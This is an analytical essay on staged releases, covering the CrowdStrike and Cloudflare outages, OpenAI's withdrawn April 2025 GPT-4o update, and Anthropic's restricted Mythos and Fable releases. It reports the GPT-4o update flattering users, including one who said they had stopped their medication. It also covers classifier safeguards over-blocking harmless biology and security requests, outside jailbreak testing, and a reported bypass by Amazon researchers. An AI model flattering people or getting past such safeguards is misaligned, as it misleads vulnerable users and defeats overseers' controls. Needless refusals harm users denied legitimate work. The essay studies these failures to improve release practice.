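CrowdStrike sells security software whose sensor runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company released new sensor code first to its own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these stages did not apply to the files that describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to detect. CrowdStrike designed those files so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

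At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that used 21 items of data, but the sensor supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read the missing item. CrowdStrike had trusted the new instructions partly because four earlier sets of the same type had worked since March. But the earlier sets accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never tried to read it, and their clean record was no evidence about this fault, however many machines had contributed to it. CrowdStrike's tests had the same gap, and its checking program was built on the wrong assumption that the sensor supplied all 21 items.

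CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices but including many that ran critical services. The withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet received the file. Someone had to start each of the others in safe mode and delete the file, as GeekWire reported. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). If the file had gone first to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have seen the problem within minutes.

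CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added tests for every new set of instructions. It also began releasing new instructions to successively larger groups of machines, with a period of monitoring after each step, and gave customers control over when and where to install them. The staged release should limit the damage from other faults that the tests miss.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

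Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or *features*, it uses. Cloudflare generated a new file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that produced this file, updating one part of the database at a time. On the updated parts, the query that built the file returned duplicate entries. The file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, the maximum that Cloudflare's traffic software could load, and the software crashed.

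Making the database change gradually made the fault harder to diagnose and did not limit its reach. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, coincidentally went down at the same time.

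Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had restored an earlier one across the network by 14:30, though some services did not recover until 17:06, according to Cloudflare (2025). According to ThousandEyes (2025), the outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services. Engineers took a little over two hours to identify the file as the trigger and almost another hour to replace it everywhere. Sending each new file to a canary first would have let them identify the trigger much sooner.

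Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would also have blocked large numbers of real visitors. A canary that measured only errors would have passed the file on those machines.

On 5 December another instant configuration change disrupted 28% of the applications on Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare acknowledged that its software releases had to pass several gates, starting with employees' own traffic, but its configuration changes did not. By May 2026 it had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If the traffic software cannot read a new bot file, it now keeps using the old one. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage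 of traffic.

The repair programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new task meant to remove blocks of internet addresses at customers' request. A bug made it select every customer-owned block. It removed them gradually, and when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, were offline. Restoring them all took over four more hours because the task had also deleted some of their settings. No automatic threshold stopped the task, so the slow pace protected the other blocks only because a person noticed the problem.

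### Changes that count as data

CrowdStrike described the kind of file that crashed Windows as "configuration data; it is not code". The distinction is technically reasonable, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a change can do. The companies had a reason for the exemption, since a defence against a new attack protects nobody until it is released. But a wait of a few minutes would have exposed either fault. AWS was already releasing configuration in the same kind of stages as code in 2020, and Microsoft describes a similar policy for Azure. Cloudflare has since concluded that near-instant release is rarely necessary.

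In an AI system, much of what determines the output looks like data. The refund shop's system has a *prompt*, instructions that the model receives with every request. An employee could add "be firm with repeat claimants" to it and alter thousands of decisions that day without releasing any code. The system may also look up the returns policy in a shared folder, and if someone saves an old version there, that version applies to every customer at once. Lowering the escalation threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 may take one click on a settings page. If the supplier replaces the underlying model but keeps its name, the system's behaviour changes without anyone at the shop doing anything.

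The shop can stage most of these changes by keeping the old prompt, documents and settings alongside the new ones and sending 5% of customers to the new set. It should assign each customer, rather than each request, to one version, because someone refused by the new version may ask again and reach the old one, which would make the comparison less reliable. A supplier's update is harder to stage because the shop needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version and run the next one beside it. Without such a contract, it can only compare results before and after the update.

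Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies*, guidance on releasing AI agents, warns that a new prompt or model version can change outputs without affecting speed or error rates. It recommends scoring output quality at each stage. But it also lists switching all traffic at once as best suited to configuration changes, so a team that treats prompts as configuration could follow this advice and skip the stages.

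### Faults that do not cause errors

Cloud operators can compare versions quickly because machines record crashes automatically, but when an AI system gives bad advice, the log shows a normal response. Operators can still count some things automatically, such as refusals. Suppose the system refuses 10% of requests with the old prompt and 15% with the new one. If the canary, the small share of traffic sent to the new version, receives 500 requests a day, it will show a clear difference after one day, with about 75 refusals instead of 50. Somebody then has to read the refusals to find out whether they were justified.

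Expert review is much slower. Suppose the new prompt raises the share of wrong refusals from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop needs experts to judge about 3,000 requests from each version. At 50 requests per version a day, this takes 60 days.

Operators cannot rely on complaints alone to reveal problems. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* cautions that a lack of user reports can hide a problem, and advises operators to monitor usage as well. A customer wrongly refused £20 may shop elsewhere without complaining. Users may even prefer a worse system at first. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its user tests but failed after release.

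## OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week because it flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US officials, collects users' reports of worse replies. ChatGPT praised one user for speaking their truth after they claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

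Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means putting a person's approval ahead of a truthful or useful answer. Most of what outsiders know about the release comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, add some missing details and contradict OpenAI's account on one point.

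### How the update made the model flatter people

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. It gives the model a prompt, scores the responses on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also used fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

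A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 15% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.55 to 6.45. If they count for 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.35 to 6.65. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight away from the main signal would look harmless when tested separately, and only a test of the combined model could reveal the problem. OpenAI tested the combined model in four ways.

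### What the checks reported

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on stored prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Passed |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
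| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Thumbs, preferences between paired answers, and usage | Users liked it |

A bad result on OpenAI's main safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception but used them mainly to track progress. Its launch checks did not test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

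OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody included that discussion in the formal test results. The release is harder to excuse if OpenAI's own staff had identified the fault than if the model had only felt vaguely wrong to them.

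A sycophancy test might not have stopped the release. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, argues that OpenAI should certainly have had one, but also asks what it would have shown. Comparing a new version with the current one, as cloud operators do, works badly when both have the same fault. The version of GPT-4o already in use was somewhat sycophantic, so a test that only looked for deterioration could have passed a slightly worse update. The test would have needed a fixed limit on acceptable sycophancy.

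### Why users' approval could not reveal the fault

Users like flattery, so their approval can rise as a chatbot becomes more flattering. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used such ratings in the A/B test, so the test partly measured whether the training had improved the model's ratings.

A larger test would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much users liked the model, but no more information about whether its advice was any good. If users preferred the flattering version in 55% of 1,000 paired comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 58%. With 100,000 comparisons, it would narrow to between 54.7% and 55.3%.

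The way OpenAI chose the update made this worse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions, narrowed them down by intelligence and safety scores, and gave a handful to users. OpenAI then chose the version, known internally as HH, whose answers users preferred and which brought them back most often. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, this procedure would tend to pick one of the more flattering ones.

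People also rate an answer straight away, before they see the consequences. Someone who leaves a job with the chatbot's encouragement may press thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later. OpenAI concluded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It already had reason for caution from earlier research. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 Anthropic study of 266 common misconceptions, in which models trained to predict human preferences often rated a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception above an accurate one.

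Averages can also hide strong objections. If 60% of users slightly prefer the new version and 10% find it unbearable, the overall result still looks good. OpenAI's most vocal users began complaining as soon as the update was public and explained what was wrong, which a thumbs-down rating does not show.

An evaluator could run a better test by submitting the same business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts, which would not rely on approval. The Model Spec already contained the principle behind this test, that models should not change the facts in an answer to suit the user's stated opinion.

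### The rollout and rollback

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday, 26–27 April | Monitored usage and feedback, concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

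OpenAI monitored the public release for two days, but only after the update had reached everyone. Holding the update at 1% of users over the weekend would have exposed about 5 million weekly users instead of up to 500 million. A pause helps only if somebody looks for the right problem, and the A/B test had already given OpenAI a period of limited exposure. Still, 5 million people would probably have produced many public complaints.

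Changing the standing instructions softened the behaviour quickly. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form in place for months.

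Nobody has measured how much harm the April version did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases extend beyond the few days when that version was in use, and some of the troubling conversations began before its release.

### The decision to release

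OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and the A/B test were positive. It wrote "we decided to launch" and later called this "the wrong call", but did not name anyone who made the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, was overseeing the update, but do not say who gave final approval. In July, Georgetown Law listed who had authorised the release among the questions still open.

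OpenAI's account does not mention any rule for weighing experts' unmeasured concerns. The main safety evaluations could block a launch, but an expert's report that the model "felt slightly off" had no defined consequence. In a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Willison (2025) judged that the biggest mistake was apparently letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts.

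OpenAI had a reasonable case for trusting the numbers. A few staff members may dislike a change that would help most users, and a company that stopped every time a tester felt uneasy would release very little. At Microsoft, a team wrongly insisted that its release was sound and had Gandalf's automatic stop bypassed. In both cases the warning was correct, and the release went ahead before anyone had found out what had caused the warning.

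A company can estimate how seriously to take such a warning. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers report unease about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. If they report unease about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault is 31%. A good A/B test result would normally lower that figure, but if the suspected fault is flattery, a faulty update is at least as likely to do well as a sound one, so a good result is no reason to lower it. A 31% chance of a serious fault would easily justify taking a few days to read conversations before release. To use real numbers, OpenAI would need a record of how often its testers' past concerns had proved right.

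OpenAI also partly defended its approach, arguing that evaluations cannot catch everything and that real use helps to reveal subtle problems. It said it would keep moving quickly to fix them. On this view, a company that finds and reverses a fault within days has a process that works. OpenAI was quick to recognise the problem, doing so within about three days of starting the rollout, whereas Cruise's driverless taxis kept carrying passengers for 22 days after one dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI then published enough detail for others to learn from, and Willison compared its account to a good report on a software outage.

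The argument is strongest for faults nobody could have foreseen, but OpenAI's own testers had noticed this one before launch. Reversing the update also could not undo anything people had done on its advice. OpenAI caught HH quickly because its flattery was blatant enough to become a public joke. The March version, whose flattery was subtler, had stayed in use for a month, and OpenAI went back to it when it withdrew HH.

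### The promised reforms

Most importantly, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do this on the basis of indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

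The plan had no named final decision-maker, no set number of tester objections that would block a launch, and no minimum time for each stage of a rollout. In November, Georgetown Law (2025) proposed that AI companies make specific executives responsible for sycophancy and publish who authorised each release. The following month, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies asking them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). Their requests included named executives and well-documented procedures for recalling a model (Fox Rothschild, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs*, 2025).

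### Evidence from later releases

OpenAI later began to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, gives sycophancy scores on stored prompts, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in early A/B tests with users, which it had not done in its April A/B test. Sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

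The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of score is then used to measure the result, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the score detects. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critic accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term but worries that subtler flattery will be more dangerous. Some independent evidence is encouraging. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

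OpenAI has since addressed part of that weakness. By November 2025 it had added mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT) to its standard safety checks before release. Before a March 2026 launch, it introduced tests that simulate long conversations, in which the simulated user reacts to what the model writes.

All these evaluations require someone to have thought of the fault beforehand. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to find faults nobody anticipated. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the new answers for unwanted behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the method's estimates of how often 20 known kinds of bad behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method cannot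 measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, but HH's flattery was far more common. Because it replaces only one answer, it also cannot show a user and a model encouraging each other over several weeks.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now blocks launches because of a model's behaviour. System cards cover only the models it has released, so they don't show how many it held back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. Commercial pressure remains. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff in October 2025 that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until February 2026, when it still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models, as Silberling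 (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

The clearest later conflict between a warning and a reassuring live test came in August 2026, when OpenAI again updated ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, has no section on sycophancy but reports the long-conversation tests. On deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop that tripled the share of unacceptable responses. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad responses in live tests.

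This was a better reason than the one OpenAI had in April 2025, because the live tests were designed to detect harmful answers instead of popular ones. But live tests are poor at detecting rare problems. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and bad responses in those conversations rise from 1% to 3%, a test of 100,000 conversations would contain on average three bad responses instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. It had made the same promise three months earlier in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

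## Anthropic's restricted release of the Mythos models

OpenAI's flattering update reached every ChatGPT user within two days. A year later, on 7 April 2026, its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

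A model like Mythos helps both people who repair software and people who attack it, so Anthropic wanted those who repair it to have the model first. Its programme for this, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

| Date (2026) | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
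| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive security work |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met Anthropic's security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with safeguards on risky requests |
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards |
| August | Users of some security companies' products | Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills |
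| 6 October | Security teams that pass vetting | Mythos 5.1 and other models, at three levels of access |
| 9 November | The public, and vetted security and life-science organisations | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 respectively |

Anthropic chose the June group for its reach. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the August step expanded access through products that defenders already used. Anthropic also offers $35 million in credits to help volunteers and others secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

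### One model under two sets of limits

In April, Anthropic mainly limited who could use Mythos Preview. It expected its partners to look for flaws in their own systems, but the model was equally able to attack someone else's. With Fable 5, Anthropic let everyone use the model and limited the tasks instead. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* examine each exchange. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The refund shop's escalation threshold works similarly, but it sends cases to a person rather than a weaker AI system.

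Fable and Mythos have remained the same model with different limits. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On most work the limits make little difference. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. But on offensive security tasks, Fable 5 with its classifiers on made no progress in tests that did not try to evade them.

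Anyone who evaded the safeguards would be using something close to Mythos. Anthropic had therefore planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Before releasing Fable 5, it also paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, that result rules out only a rate above about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours of similar effort. If the model had 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them spent an hour trying, they would spend 1,000 hours in total, about as long as the outsiders did. The skill of the people trying probably matters more than the hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

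Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" on 9 June. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. It published no threshold that would explain the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also remarked on the speed, noting that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

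### Who approves a release

Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risk name decision owners by job title. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's Risk Report, published every three to six months, is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors.

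The Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create. The Trust may also demand an outside review of a report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The policy's record of changes shows that these roles have stayed the same since Mythos Preview came out, except that the Trust gained its powers over outside review on 29 April.

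This is much clearer than OpenAI's "we decided to launch", but it has a weakness. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so they apparently have a large say in whether an argument about other companies is important enough to need the board's approval. In June Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that its safeguards made the risks comparable to those of models already on the market. The launch announcement does not name anyone who approved the release.

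The policy also has no threshold for the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Its four thresholds cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. Anthropic assesses cybersecurity under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as the strongest model for cybersecurity that the company had released, yet places it in the framework's lower risk category. Anthropic's leaders therefore appear to have used their own judgment to go further than their written thresholds required. They deserve credit for that, but the thresholds would not stop future leaders from deciding differently.

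### What version 3 changed

Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published six weeks before Mythos Preview, kept capability thresholds but changed what happens when a model crosses one. Anthropic now promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, but only if the model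 can automate AI research, so this promise did not apply to its lead in cybersecurity.

Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Second, Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

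The threshold for automated research illustrates the first problem. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this conclusion relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic revised the wording again in April and July, and acknowledged that the threshold was hard to define in a way anyone could apply. A company that changes a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion, even if the old threshold was badly defined.

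In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund objected most strongly to the removal of the commitment to pause. They thought removing it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their rules. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and suggested requiring the board's approval for any model above a certain capability.

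They nevertheless came to see the new version more favourably. The old commitment had always allowed an exception if competitors did not take similar precautions, and they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. The old commitment had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They preferred an honest weaker promise to a strong one that Anthropic would not keep. Anthropic has since said explicitly that it remains free to pause, and the Trust's new powers partly address the complaint about self-assessment. Anthropic has not adopted the proposal about the board.

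### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

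The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all the models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

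Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also reported that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered both extraordinarily strong. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

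Anthropic had cleared Fable 5 for release through its own process, but the government overrode that decision. There is a good argument for giving an outside authority this power, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier and stood to gain from selling its best model widely, while the government had no such stake. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

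The order was a crude control. The reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also stopped Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity safeguards and went only to vetted organisations. Although the rule was about foreigners, it also cut off Americans. California's regulator, by contrast, barred Waymo's cars only from freeways and told the company what it had to prove. Anthropic had to negotiate with the government to find out what would satisfy it, and Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what steps Anthropic had taken.

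Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale could give both sides a stop threshold to refer to, though the companies writing it would also be subject to it.

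The government has kept a role in these releases. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States while it discussed wider access with the government. OpenAI, under similar pressure, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved.

### Flaws found, and flaws repaired

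By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 each in eight weeks. This is the strongest evidence that early access was useful. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone has confirmed it, written a fix and persuaded users to install it, and Anthropic wrote that these steps had become the bottleneck. If confirming and fixing each flaw took one working day, 10,000 flaws would take one engineer about 40 years. Many partners have also used Mythos Preview to write fixes, which should speed up this work.

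In April Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the flaws its partners had fixed, where it could disclose them. The number of flaws fixed is a better measure than the number found, but it would not show how many fixes depended on Mythos. Weaker models can find some flaws too, a fact Anthropic relied on in its defence of Fable 5, and Glasswing had no comparison group searching similar software with an older model.

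### Unauthorised access

A list of approved users protects the public only if everyone on it guards their access. VKTR, a technology news site, ran a headline about an unauthorised group reportedly accessing Anthropic's most dangerous AI days after its launch, apparently meaning Mythos Preview. A headline is weak evidence, but the risk is plausible. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance each year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is then 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

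Anthropic can disable a stolen login but could not recall a stolen copy of the model. It also keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, which helps it detect misuse spread across many requests. Some business customers objected, and Anthropic has since developed a system that stores the records on the customer's own infrastructure.

### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

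Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In a hypothetical case where one request in 10,000 is an attack, classifiers that catch it but also block 3% of harmless requests would stop about 300 harmless requests for every attack.

The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions on average. If they triggered at random, a user with 20 sessions a week would have up to a 64% chance of triggering them at least once that week. In practice they mostly affected particular professions, because almost any question about biology or chemistry went to the weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had already complained about earlier Claude models refusing harmless requests, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 would also refuse such requests at first.

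Anthropic has since relaxed the limits. Users of its programming tool saw about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and the biology safeguards now trigger 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. Life sciences research requests still go to an Opus model unless the user has joined the verification programme.

Part of the reduction came from changing the task limit, which lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Finding flaws was half of the skill that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April, and within six months anyone could use a Claude model of that class to do it. Anthropic reasoned that finding flaws is work that defenders do. Attackers also need to find flaws, so the safeguard now depends on how much harder it is to write an exploit without the model's help.

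### How much time the restriction bought

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The greatest concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

If open-weight models trail the leading models on cybersecurity by six to seven months, which is only an assumption, they would have matched Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. The first 50 organisations would then have had six or seven months' warning, plus the few weeks for which many of them had used the model before the announcement. The 150 that Anthropic added in June would have had four or five months at most. A security team that first became eligible on 6 October would have had a month or less.

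Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The first 200 partners are a tiny fraction of these, though a fix to Windows or Linux protects people well beyond the company that writes it. A hospital running old software that no partner maintains gained little from the delay.

The time needed for repairs also reduces the benefit. If it takes three months after finding a flaw to install the repair on most computers, a partner with a six-month lead can finish this work only for flaws it finds in the first three months. Flaws it finds later will still be open on many computers when attackers have a comparable model. For the organisations that joined in June, the useful period would have been one or two months.

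## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

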